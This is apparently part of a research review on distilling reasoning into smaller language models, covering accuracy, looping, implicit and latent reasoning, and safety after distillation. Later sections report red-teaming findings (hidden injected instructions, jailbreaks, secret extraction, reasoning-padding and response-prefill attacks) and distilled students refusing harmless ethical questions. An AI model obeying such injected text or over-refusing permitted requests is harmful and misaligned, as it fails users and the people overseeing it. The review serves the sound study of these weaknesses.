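| Student and test | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, weaker teacher | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.9% → 86.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
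| Qwen3-8B, second medical exam (MedMCQA) | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science (ARC-Challenge) | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

The first two rows use a majority vote, and the others use a single answer. The larger Qwen students lost less step accuracy than the smaller ones. Mistral-7B, which was the weakest at the start, improved in both respects.

The student's answers could improve while its explanations got worse because multiple-choice questions are scored only on the chosen option. Of the 159 questions that the student newly got right by majority vote, the correct option had already been its second most common answer in 123, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the result. An explanation contains many claims that this scoring does not test, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student learned to write specific, expert-sounding claims without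 the knowledge to get each one right. The error rate rose most in steps that propose or weigh possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%.

The increase in error rate ranged from 7.7 to 19.8 percentage points, depending on the judge and its instructions. When the judge did not see the correct answer, error rates on a subset still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. A clinician who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source marked as wrong 27.4% of the original student's steps, 40.7% of the distilled student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The difference between the two students agrees with the judges' results, but in so small a sample it could be due to chance if the three models contributed about equally. These explanations average only seven to nine steps, so the experiment does not show what happens in traces thousands of tokens long.

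### Reasoning that a student cannot continue

A correct trace is of limited use to a student that cannot follow it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Imitation* by showing a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and letting it finish. They used 1,000 solutions, with four attempts at each length, and called the share of successful completions "prefix recovery".

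| Student | All solutions | "Robust" half | "Fragile" half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.5% | – | – |
| 4 billion | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

Before the test, Li and colleagues chose 500 solutions with a high estimated chance of success and 500 with a low one, matched for length, so the overall percentages do not represent a typical set of solutions. Seeing more of a solution helped the smallest student most on the low-chance group. The gap between its recovery rates on the two groups fell from 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution to 23 after three quarters.

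Li and colleagues also compared two training losses. The usual loss raises the student's probability for the teacher's recorded token. The other, the reverse KL divergence, compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for all tokens, and heavily penalizes high student probabilities for tokens with low teacher probabilities. For small students, the two losses often pushed the probabilities in different directions on fragile solutions. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter one barely changed which solutions caused this conflict for the smallest student (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the conflict depended mainly on the student.

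Training with the reverse KL divergence raised the 0.6-billion-parameter student's score on olympiad problems from 21.2% to 25.5%. The gain was 2.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters and zero at 4 billion, and at 8 billion the score fell by one point. Li and colleagues conclude that matching the teacher's full probabilities helps most when a student is too small to continue many correct solutions. However, some of the decline in gains may come from a change in training method, because they updated all the parameters of the two smaller students but used LoRA, a more restricted method, for the two larger ones. The gains in programming also shrank with student size, but they were only six, four, three and one out of 164 problems.

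#### When a stronger teacher helps less

Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that small models can struggle to learn from the traces of stronger reasoners, and that the best teacher size depends on the student. If a trace skips steps that are easy for a large model, a small one may learn to imitate the wording without being able to work out the missing steps. A teacher closer to the student's level may then be more useful, even though it solves fewer problems.

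A stronger teacher can improve a student's answers more than a weaker one does while also adding more errors to its reasoning. In the medical experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the 8-billion-parameter student's majority-vote accuracy by 9.7 points, compared with 4.1 for a weaker teacher, so a developer who looked only at the answers would choose DeepSeek-V3.2. But it also raised the share of wrong steps by about 20 points, compared with 10.5 for the weaker teacher.

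### Hard, long and altered problems

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a teacher and its students on AIME problems. A response counted as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 words or word fragments at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%. The student looped in 51% of its responses on the harder problems and 13% on the easier ones.

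A student that copied the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in learning. Pipis and colleagues reproduced one such error in small transformers trained on written-out walks through a star-shaped graph. From the center, the walker can take one of five branches, and only one leads to the goal. In the training data, it takes the correct branch 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. A student that cannot tell the branches apart minimizes its loss by dividing the 70% among them:

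| Action at the center | Probability in the data | Probability for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct branch | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Each of the four wrong branches | 0 | 0.14 |
| Return to the start | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The student has learned the exact probability of giving up but not how to make progress, so giving up is now its most probable action. If it always takes the most probable action, it returns to the start forever. In a real trace, returning to the start might correspond to restating a known fact or rechecking an earlier step. A student can thus pick up the teacher's habit of checking its work more easily than the insight that should come next.

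Sampling less probable tokens breaks most loops but does not correct the underlying probabilities. At settings where the OpenThinker students rarely looped, they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Hard problems also tend to need long traces, so the comparison does not show how much difficulty and length each contribute to the looping.

#### Problems missing from the training data

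Filtering for correct answers removes the problems that the teacher solves least often. Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 traces per problem from Qwen3-32B and found no correct trace for about 13% of hard AIME 2025 problems. A student trained on the filtered data would get no examples of those problems. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, produces a training target for every position it searches, whether or not the target is correct. Sampling more traces helps only slowly. If a teacher solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 53% with 64 attempts and still 28% with 128.

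Zhang and colleagues recover some of these problems by giving the teacher a hint based on the known answer. They find the step in the first third of a failed trace where the teacher's uncertainty rises most sharply, and restart the teacher just before it with the hint. They then discard the 20% of repaired traces that look most like jumps to the answer. This improved on ordinary filtered distillation in their tests, but it creates a new risk that a teacher given a hint will write convincing reasoning that would not have led to the answer without it.

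#### Altered questions

Distilled students may also depend more on the wording or direction of a question than their teachers do. *Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student that can work out how many apples remain after someone gives away two of five, but cannot work backwards from the remaining three to the original five. The paper reports that distilled models lose more accuracy than their teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on altered test questions, such as ones that ask what would follow if a premise changed. The comparison may favor the teacher, since Gemini 1.5 Pro also generated the altered questions.

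### Transfer to new tasks

Despite these weaknesses, students seem to do more than memorize traces. DeepSeek's mathematics training problems all came from competitions before 2023, and its students still did well on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues trained their smallest student on simple school problems, and its score on olympiad problems rose. Liu and colleagues found some transfer between subjects. Their student trained on 10,000 science questions scored 48.0% on olympiad mathematics when they selected the answers with the most teacher sentences, and 44.0% when they selected answers at random.

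Transfer is less certain when the new task requires different knowledge. The medical student model of Jiang and colleagues carried the teacher's way of writing over to the second medical exam, but its answers did not improve there, and its reasoning steps got worse by almost as much as on the first.

### Practice on the student's own reasoning

In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects traces that the student has begun. This helps most when the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. Pipis and colleagues checked one such case by cutting off a trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before it entered a final loop and letting QwQ-32B continue. The teacher escaped the loop and made substantial progress, so its guidance at that point would have been valuable. Training data made up of the teacher's own traces might never include such a point.

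*LoOPSD* (2026) applies on-policy distillation without a larger model. As in AlphaZero, the teacher is the student's own network with extra computation, in this case from running some layers repeatedly for each token. The finished students run their layers in the ordinary order, and in the main comparison each of the four outperformed its original model on all five tests. With up to 400 tokens of reasoning, two larger students scored 95.1% and 93.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93.0% and 92.6% for CRISP, a rival method.

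Those gains were measured on short reasoning about fairly easy problems. DeepSeek's mathematics traces are about fifteen times longer than the 400-token limit, so a loop or a wrong turn can do much more damage in them.

Tan and colleagues train a student to answer a series of questions about a problem, such as why subtraction is the right operation, and then solve the problem. The student learns to match the teacher's answers to the questions. It also earns a reward for a correct solution, plus a bonus if the full series of questions leads to better results than a shorter one. With a 7-billion-parameter student, the method beat the best earlier distillation methods by an average of 6% across 12 datasets. But the reward depends on the final answer, so by itself it would not correct the false intermediate claims that Jiang and colleagues found in traces with correct answers.

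## Language models trained to answer without the reasoning

In answer-only distillation, the student never sees its teacher's reasoning, so it is the closest counterpart in language to a chess network without search. The student still generates its answer one token at a time, which gives it some room to work things out in a long answer, but a one-word answer has to come almost entirely from a single pass through the network.

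### Four procedures turned into direct answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. (Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking System 2 and fast, automatic thinking System 1.) As the teacher, the model wrote intermediate text before answering, sometimes over several prompts. Yu and colleagues kept the answers that passed a consistency check, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the model to give those answers directly. The check was usually a majority vote over repeated attempts. When the task was to judge two responses, the verdict had to stay the same when their order was reversed.

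| Task | What the teacher does first | Before training | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Restates the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following a coin through several flips | Restates the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question | Rewrites the question without the opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging two responses (agreement with people) | Lists criteria and scores each one | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
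| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Solves the problem step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The student beats its teacher on three tasks, partly because it learns from filtered answers, which are more reliable than a single attempt by the teacher. Without the filter, its score on the last-letter task drops from 98.0% to 87.5%. Training without any reasoning also accounts for some of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it scored 69.5% on that task. The same control gave no improvement on the coin task, but a clearer prompt alone raised the untrained model's score there from 56.1% to 66.8%.

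The judging task is the best example of successful compression. The student gives its verdict in four tokens, while the teacher writes about 2,100. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the student's verdict in 12.2% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the teacher and 56.7% for the original model. The filter had removed every inconsistent verdict from the training data, so the student learned consistency directly. On MT-bench, a separate set of questions, the student also agreed with people more often than its teacher did (72.4% against 64.5%). In the coin and trivia tasks, the student still writes 50 to 60 tokens per answer and may be doing some of the reasoning in those tokens.

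The student did not improve at mathematics. Errors in the training answers cannot explain this, since 56.8% of those answers were right, eight times the student's own accuracy. Nor was the student narrowly missing the right answers, as chess networks often do, because a majority vote over ten attempts raised its accuracy only to 7.4%. However, the training set had only 7,461 questions.

### Removing the steps gradually

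A student can also learn from the teacher's steps and then learn to answer without them, which is called implicit chain of thought. An early version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one network to predict a teacher's internal activations as the teacher wrote out its reasoning. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) replaced this with a simpler method that needs no separate teacher model.

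To multiply 12 by 34, their model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408, with the digits of every number in reverse order. Training then removes the first token of the working, later the second, and so on until only the question and answer remain. If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the working, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far, the loss is

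−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x)

In the main experiments, s rises by eight with each pass through the data. Once s reaches m, the loss is the same as in ordinary training on answers. Any advantage over ordinary training must therefore come from the parameter values reached in the earlier stages.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 117 million parameters:

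| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Writes the working | Trained only on answers | Working removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the student that skips the intermediate steps is about 11 times as fast as the model that writes them out. This is consistent with the theoretical limits on sequential computation because multiplication is in TC⁰. The student also writes up to 18 digits of the product, starting from the units, and uses a separate pass through the network for each digit.

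With eleven-digit numbers, the model could no longer drop all of the reasoning, but a version that dropped part of it still got more than 70% right, at four times the original speed. The training is also fragile. It failed on seven-digit numbers when 16 tokens were removed per pass instead of eight, and one of two nine-digit runs failed even though they differed only in their random seed.

Results on GSM8K vary widely between models. The last column shows how much of the gap the method closed between answering directly and writing out the steps.

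| Model | Writes the steps | Trained only on answers | Steps removed gradually | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

The written solutions in this training set are only about 20 tokens long, so the method has not been tested here on anything like DeepSeek-R1's traces of several thousand tokens. With answer-only training, Mistral reached 38% after 378,000 examples, while the Llama model that Yu and colleagues trained, which is ten times as large, stayed at 7% after 7,461. The two models differ in other ways, but the amount of data probably matters a great deal.

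### Why answers alone do not teach multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the smallest network that can learn to multiply four-digit numbers through gradual removal of the reasoning. The network has two layers and gets every product right. An identical network trained only on answers gets fewer than 1% right, as does a 12-layer network trained the same way.

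Let a₀, a₁ and so on be the digits of one number, starting from the units, and b₀, b₁ and so on those of the other. Digit k of the product comes from the sum

sₖ = Σ aᵢ bⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

plus the carry from the previous column. The last digit of the total is the digit to write, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the sums are 8, 10 and 3, which give 8, then 0 with a carry of 1, then 4. A middle digit of a long product depends on many pairs of digits and on every carry before it.

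The successful network divides this work between its layers. In the first layer, each attention head combines a pair of digits and stores the result at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collects the stored results needed to compute the current digit. Bai and colleagues could read the column total, including the carry, from this network's activations far more accurately than from those of the answer-trained network. The answer-trained network learned the first three digits and the last digit of the product, but never learned the middle four.

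Bai and colleagues then trained a network on answers while also requiring its activations to predict the running total for each digit. It learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written intermediate steps. The network therefore has enough capacity for the calculation but does not learn it from answers alone. Programs trained on seven-heap Nim similarly failed to learn a rule that their networks could in principle represent.

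*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a single row of digits. Laying out the products of digit pairs in a two-dimensional grid makes each step depend only on neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. That network applies the same local rule repeatedly, so it also performs sequential steps. Like the extra training target of Bai and colleagues, the grid relies on its designers' knowledge of how to multiply.

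### Reasoning in activations instead of words

Latent reasoning models do some step-by-step computation without writing it out. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes them as reading the question, then feeding the activations at the last position back in as the next input. After K such steps, the model starts writing its answer. Coconut, one of the best-known methods, trains the model by gradually replacing written steps with latent ones. CODI has the model distill its own written reasoning into latent steps. *SIM-CoT* (2025) adds a training signal for each latent step, which makes training more stable.

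Existing latent reasoning methods typically use only about ten latent steps, according to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026). In a 12-layer network, ten steps and the pass that begins the answer run through 132 layers in sequence. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do without passing through readable text. By that measure, latent reasoning allows more hidden computation than answer-only distillation, though its outputs may be just as short.

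A latent reasoning step can represent more than one possible continuation. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes Coconut's activations as holding several lines of reasoning at once, which resembles a search that explores many branches in parallel. This reduces precision. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that latent reasoning is better than written reasoning at exploring alternatives but worse at carrying out exact calculations.

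### One model with reasoning on or off

When a student does worse than a separate teacher, the cause could be the student's size, training data or knowledge. Hybrid models, which let the user switch written reasoning on or off, rule out most of these explanations because both modes use the same parameters. AlphaZero likewise uses the same network with and without search.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives results for the larger of two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning off and at two levels of effort:

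| Test | Off | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (contest mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
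| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

Switching reasoning off lowers the model's score by 5 points on MMLU-Pro and 63 on HMMT. In software repair, the model can take up to 500 steps with a command line and a file editor, using the result of each command to choose the next. These steps serve as a form of written working, so the small drop in its software repair score is not evidence that it can solve those tasks in one pass.

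Turning reasoning off can also change how models rank against each other. Without reasoning, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats the Pro model on HMMT (40.8% to 31.7%) and on IMOAnswerBench, another set of contest problems (41.9% to 35.3%). At maximum reasoning effort, the Pro model is slightly ahead on both.

These comparisons are less clean than those made by switching off a tree search, because a model with reasoning "off" rarely answers at once. For mathematics, DeepSeek prompted the model to reason step by step even in this mode, though within a much shorter limit. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B solved 63% of AIME 2024 problems with reasoning on, using 11,394 tokens on average, and 24% with reasoning off, still using 4,062. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of reasoning. A model that did answer at once would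 probably do worse on hard mathematics, so the published gaps likely understate what written reasoning adds.

In practical tasks, how much reasoning helps does not depend simply on difficulty. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of controlling smart homes, switching off reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.2 lowered success on simple requests by 2 to 26 percentage points. The drop was smallest for questions about the state of the home and largest for requests that depended on remembered personal preferences. *AgentWebBench* (2026) found that reasoning improved the same model's web search considerably, from 20% to 35% with one method, but hardly changed the clarity and insight scores of its longer research reports.

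### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to attack?

In Go, a short search stops one attack on KataGo, but another attack often works even against a very long search. Results for language models are similarly mixed.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, worked on each input. In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to induce a particular wrong answer, such as the correct result plus one. For a fixed attack, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with malicious instructions on a web page. More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, probably because the model needs some computation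 to follow a complicated false pattern.

Forty human testers also looked for ways to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages for the three settings in between were almost the same. Attacks found at other settings worked 36% of the time when tried at the lowest setting and 19% when tried at the highest.

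Longer reasoning gave little or no protection when an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often found a version with no obvious harmful purpose, and answering it did not clearly break the rules. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but it could not settle these cases because the rules left them open.

#### Who can see the reasoning

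*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, limiting their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. The longest limit raised QwQ-32B's resistance to instructions hidden in a document from about 35% to 75%, and its protection of a secret in its prompt from about 60% to 80%. The prompts for the hidden-instruction test included a clear rule that the model should ignore such instructions. Refusal rates for openly harmful requests barely changed with the length of the reasoning.

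The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. In the hidden-instruction test, the share of traces without unsafe content from one 14-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token among L is at least

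1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being unwanted, the chance of at least one unwanted token is 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Whether such a token does harm depends on the situation. A secret that appears in a visible trace has leaked even if the answer omits it, but an injected instruction that the model repeats in its reasoning and then ignores may do no damage. Hiding the trace is only a partial defense, because a model that uses tools while it reasons can act before it answers.

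Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini, and to a lesser extent o1-preview, reason less and become easier to mislead. Fortune (2025) reported on an attack that instead fills the reasoning with harmless material. Its success rate rises as the reasoning gets longer, from 27% at the shortest length to at least 80% at the longest.

#### Safety tests with the switch

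Hybrid models allow a direct test of whether reasoning makes harmful answers more likely, but the results conflict. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) put 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen3 models of several sizes. Switching reasoning on increased the share of harmful answers at every size, and most in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025) also tested Qwen3 and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones. Since both papers tested the same model family, the disagreement probably comes from their requests or scoring. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that both open and closed models were easier to attack in reasoning mode.

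With strong additional safeguards, the difference can almost disappear. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on attempts to hijack the model while it used a web browser. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts with reasoning on and in none with it off.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes an explanation for some of these differences, which is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. It also finds that models that are already robust gain most. This fits the results involving clear rules, since reasoning can apply a rule the model has learned or been given but cannot supply one it lacks.

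The comparison with Go is also limited because KataGo's search can reach finished games, whose results are certain, while a language model's reasoning has no such outside check unless a tool provides one. The same network writes every step of the reasoning, and the attacker's text stays in its context throughout.

### Which tasks compress well

Reasoning compresses well when it mainly directs the model's attention. Ignoring a misleading opinion, or weighing two responses by several criteria, takes many words to write out, but a network can do much of the work in parallel. School mathematics problems are harder to compress because the second step often needs the result of the first, and the sequence of steps changes from one problem to the next. Multiplication also takes many steps, but the procedure is always the same, so a student model can learn it if training includes the intermediate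 results.

When DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers without reasoning, its scores drop more on contest mathematics than on tests of broad knowledge. Similarly, Leela's chess network, used without search, solves far fewer long forced mates than short ones. In both cases, the harder problems also tend to need longer solutions.

The losses in mathematics look much worse than those in chess, where the largest ChessBench student solved nearly all its puzzles without a tree search. But that student learned from about two million times as many labels as Yu and colleagues used for mathematics. Its labels also covered every legal move, so it could learn which alternatives were nearly as good, whereas a mathematics problem has a single numerical answer and a close answer counts as wrong. An answer-only student trained on far more problems, with some signal about intermediate results, might reduce the difference.

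## Safety behaviour measured before and after distillation

Researchers compare a distilled student's safety with that of its teacher, the same model before distillation, or a sibling, which is a version of the same original model that its developer trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A student that is less safe than its teacher has not fully copied it, and one that is less safe than it was before distillation has lost some safety in training. A student that is less safe only than its sibling may never have had the sibling's safety training.

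DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in much of this research, was itself easy to misuse. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73.9% of jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past safety training, succeeded against it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded. A student of DeepSeek-R1 that fails on three out of four jailbreaks may therefore have copied its teacher faithfully.

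The model a student started from can also be hard to identify. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compare all six of DeepSeek's students with instruction-trained models, but only the 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from one. The other five "before" scores therefore come from related models rather than the students' actual starting models.

### DeepSeek-R1's students in English and Chinese

Zhou and colleagues tested both the 70-billion-parameter student and Llama 3.3, the model it started from, so their results directly compare safety before and after distillation. The table gives the share of unsafe results, converted from safety rates where necessary.

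| Test | Llama 3.3 (before) | Student | DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Deceiving a victim in a phishing conversation | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Instructions injected into the input | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

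Distillation moved the student in its teacher's direction on all six tests, and the teacher was usually less safe than Llama 3.3, the student's base model. The paper concludes that distillation made the student less safe in every test, but the student resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 3.3 did. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because on two tests the student ended up less safe than both the teacher and Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning also undid some of Llama's safety training.

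Reasoning ability also made the student's failures more harmful, which a count of unsafe answers does not measure. In the phishing test, the student's score for persuasion, building rapport and arguing rose from 1.61 to 1.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.89 for DeepSeek-R1.

In the Chinese tests, models answered multiple-choice questions about which content is risky, and also faced risky questions that they should refuse to answer.

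| Student | Risks identified, before and after | Harmful answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 51.5% → 54.4% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 70.0% → 66.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69.2% → 76.5% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 91.6% → 81.9% | 0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 87.7% → 82.1% | 0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 87.4% → 82.6% | 6.9% → 3.5% |
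| Average | 76.2% → 74.0% | 5.6% → 3.1% |

The average dropped only slightly, but individual scores changed more, in both directions. The three largest students became 5 to 10 points worse at identifying risks, while two of the smaller ones improved, perhaps because they learned more Chinese from DeepSeek's data. All six became worse at recognizing discrimination, and the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy there fell from 61.5% to 36.1%.

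Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama pair compares a student with the same model before distillation, and there the two tasks gave opposite results. After distillation, the model was worse at identifying risky content, but it refused slightly more of the risky questions (55.1%, up from 52.5%) and gave half as many harmful answers. Testing whether a model recognizes risks is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it responds to them.

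### Refusals from a safer teacher

If students inherit their teacher's weaknesses, a safer teacher should produce safer students. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on the answers, without its reasoning. They evaluated the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

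| Student | Jailbreaks that succeeded before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 5.7% | 8.3% |

Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks worked on the teacher, o1-mini, so the students became less like it as more jailbreaks worked on them. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen3. Llama's increase could have been due to chance, though more of its answers became unusable. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

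Answers that are safe but come close to harmful material may be part of the problem. o1-mini often discussed a sensitive topic carefully, or answered a multiple-choice question about safe and unsafe behavior, instead of giving a short refusal. A judge model classified 33% of the training answers as "boundary" answers of this kind and 57% as simple refusals. A small student may learn from boundary answers to engage with such requests without learning where o1-mini would stop. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, two of the three students ended up safer than before distillation.

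That result suggests that the content of the answers matters, although removing them also left less data to train on. Fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training even when the new data is harmless. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate this effect from the effect of o1-mini's answers. The students also lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, which is consistent with a broader loss of earlier training.

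### Mixed results in wider tests

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, including several students of DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that distillation systematically weakens safety, though their individual results are less uniform. One attack adds text to the user's prompt that imitates the opening of a reasoning trace. On one set of harmful requests, it succeeded 7.9% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 58.6% of the time against the distilled version. But the students built on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted the same kind of attack better than their original models did. A stronger attack, which writes the opening of the model's own response, generally worked better on the students than on the original models.

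Two features of the design complicate the comparison. Some of the students started from models without instruction training, which had little safety training to lose. Li, Zhen and colleagues also count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contains harmful material, so a reasoning student can fail in two places and an ordinary model in only one. In the English jailbreak test of the 70-billion-parameter student, for example, the judge rated 28.7% of its answers safe but only 15.3% of its reasoning traces.

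*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested more than whether models refuse harmful requests, and judged only their final answers. The results below are averages over distilled students and their instruction-trained counterparts.

| Behavior | Instruction-trained | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks private data after examples that encourage it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Leaks private data after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |
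| Agrees with stereotypes under a neutral prompt | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Toxicity score under a neutral prompt | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Refuses harmless questions about ethics | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.5% | 8.2% |

After distillation, the students were more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. They protected private data better and refused many more harmless ethical questions, but were more willing to guess about events they could not know about. A developer who tested only privacy would conclude that distillation had made the models safer.

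The paper's summary figure shows safety falling from 80% to 20% and every other measure getting worse as well. The figure does not describe any one kind of model, because only the safety result comes from distilled models and the other results come from models that learned to reason in different ways. One of those other groups was fine-tuned on written reasoning traces, which is close to what DeepSeek did with its students. That group had a toxicity score of 41.9%, about twice that of the distilled group, so results for one set of students may not hold for another.

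Kini and colleagues propose measuring a model's drift from its instruction-trained counterpart by the KL divergence between their responses. Models that drifted further often behaved worse, but not always. On the toxicity prompts, the distilled model they measured had drifted slightly further than one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346 nats), yet distilled models were much less toxic on average (20.3% against 31.4%). The divergence also adds up over every token, so long reasoning traces increase it even when they contain nothing unsafe.

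### Deliberative alignment

The students of DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from mathematics, programming and science, so any change in their safety was a side effect. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed, instead trains a model to reason about safety rules. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the procedure:

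1. Developers collect harmful and harmless prompts and label each one with a safety category.
2. A reasoning model receives each prompt together with the written policy for its category, and produces a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. Another model filters out unsafe responses.
4. Developers delete the policy text and train the student on the prompt, trace and answer.
5. Reinforcement learning often follows.

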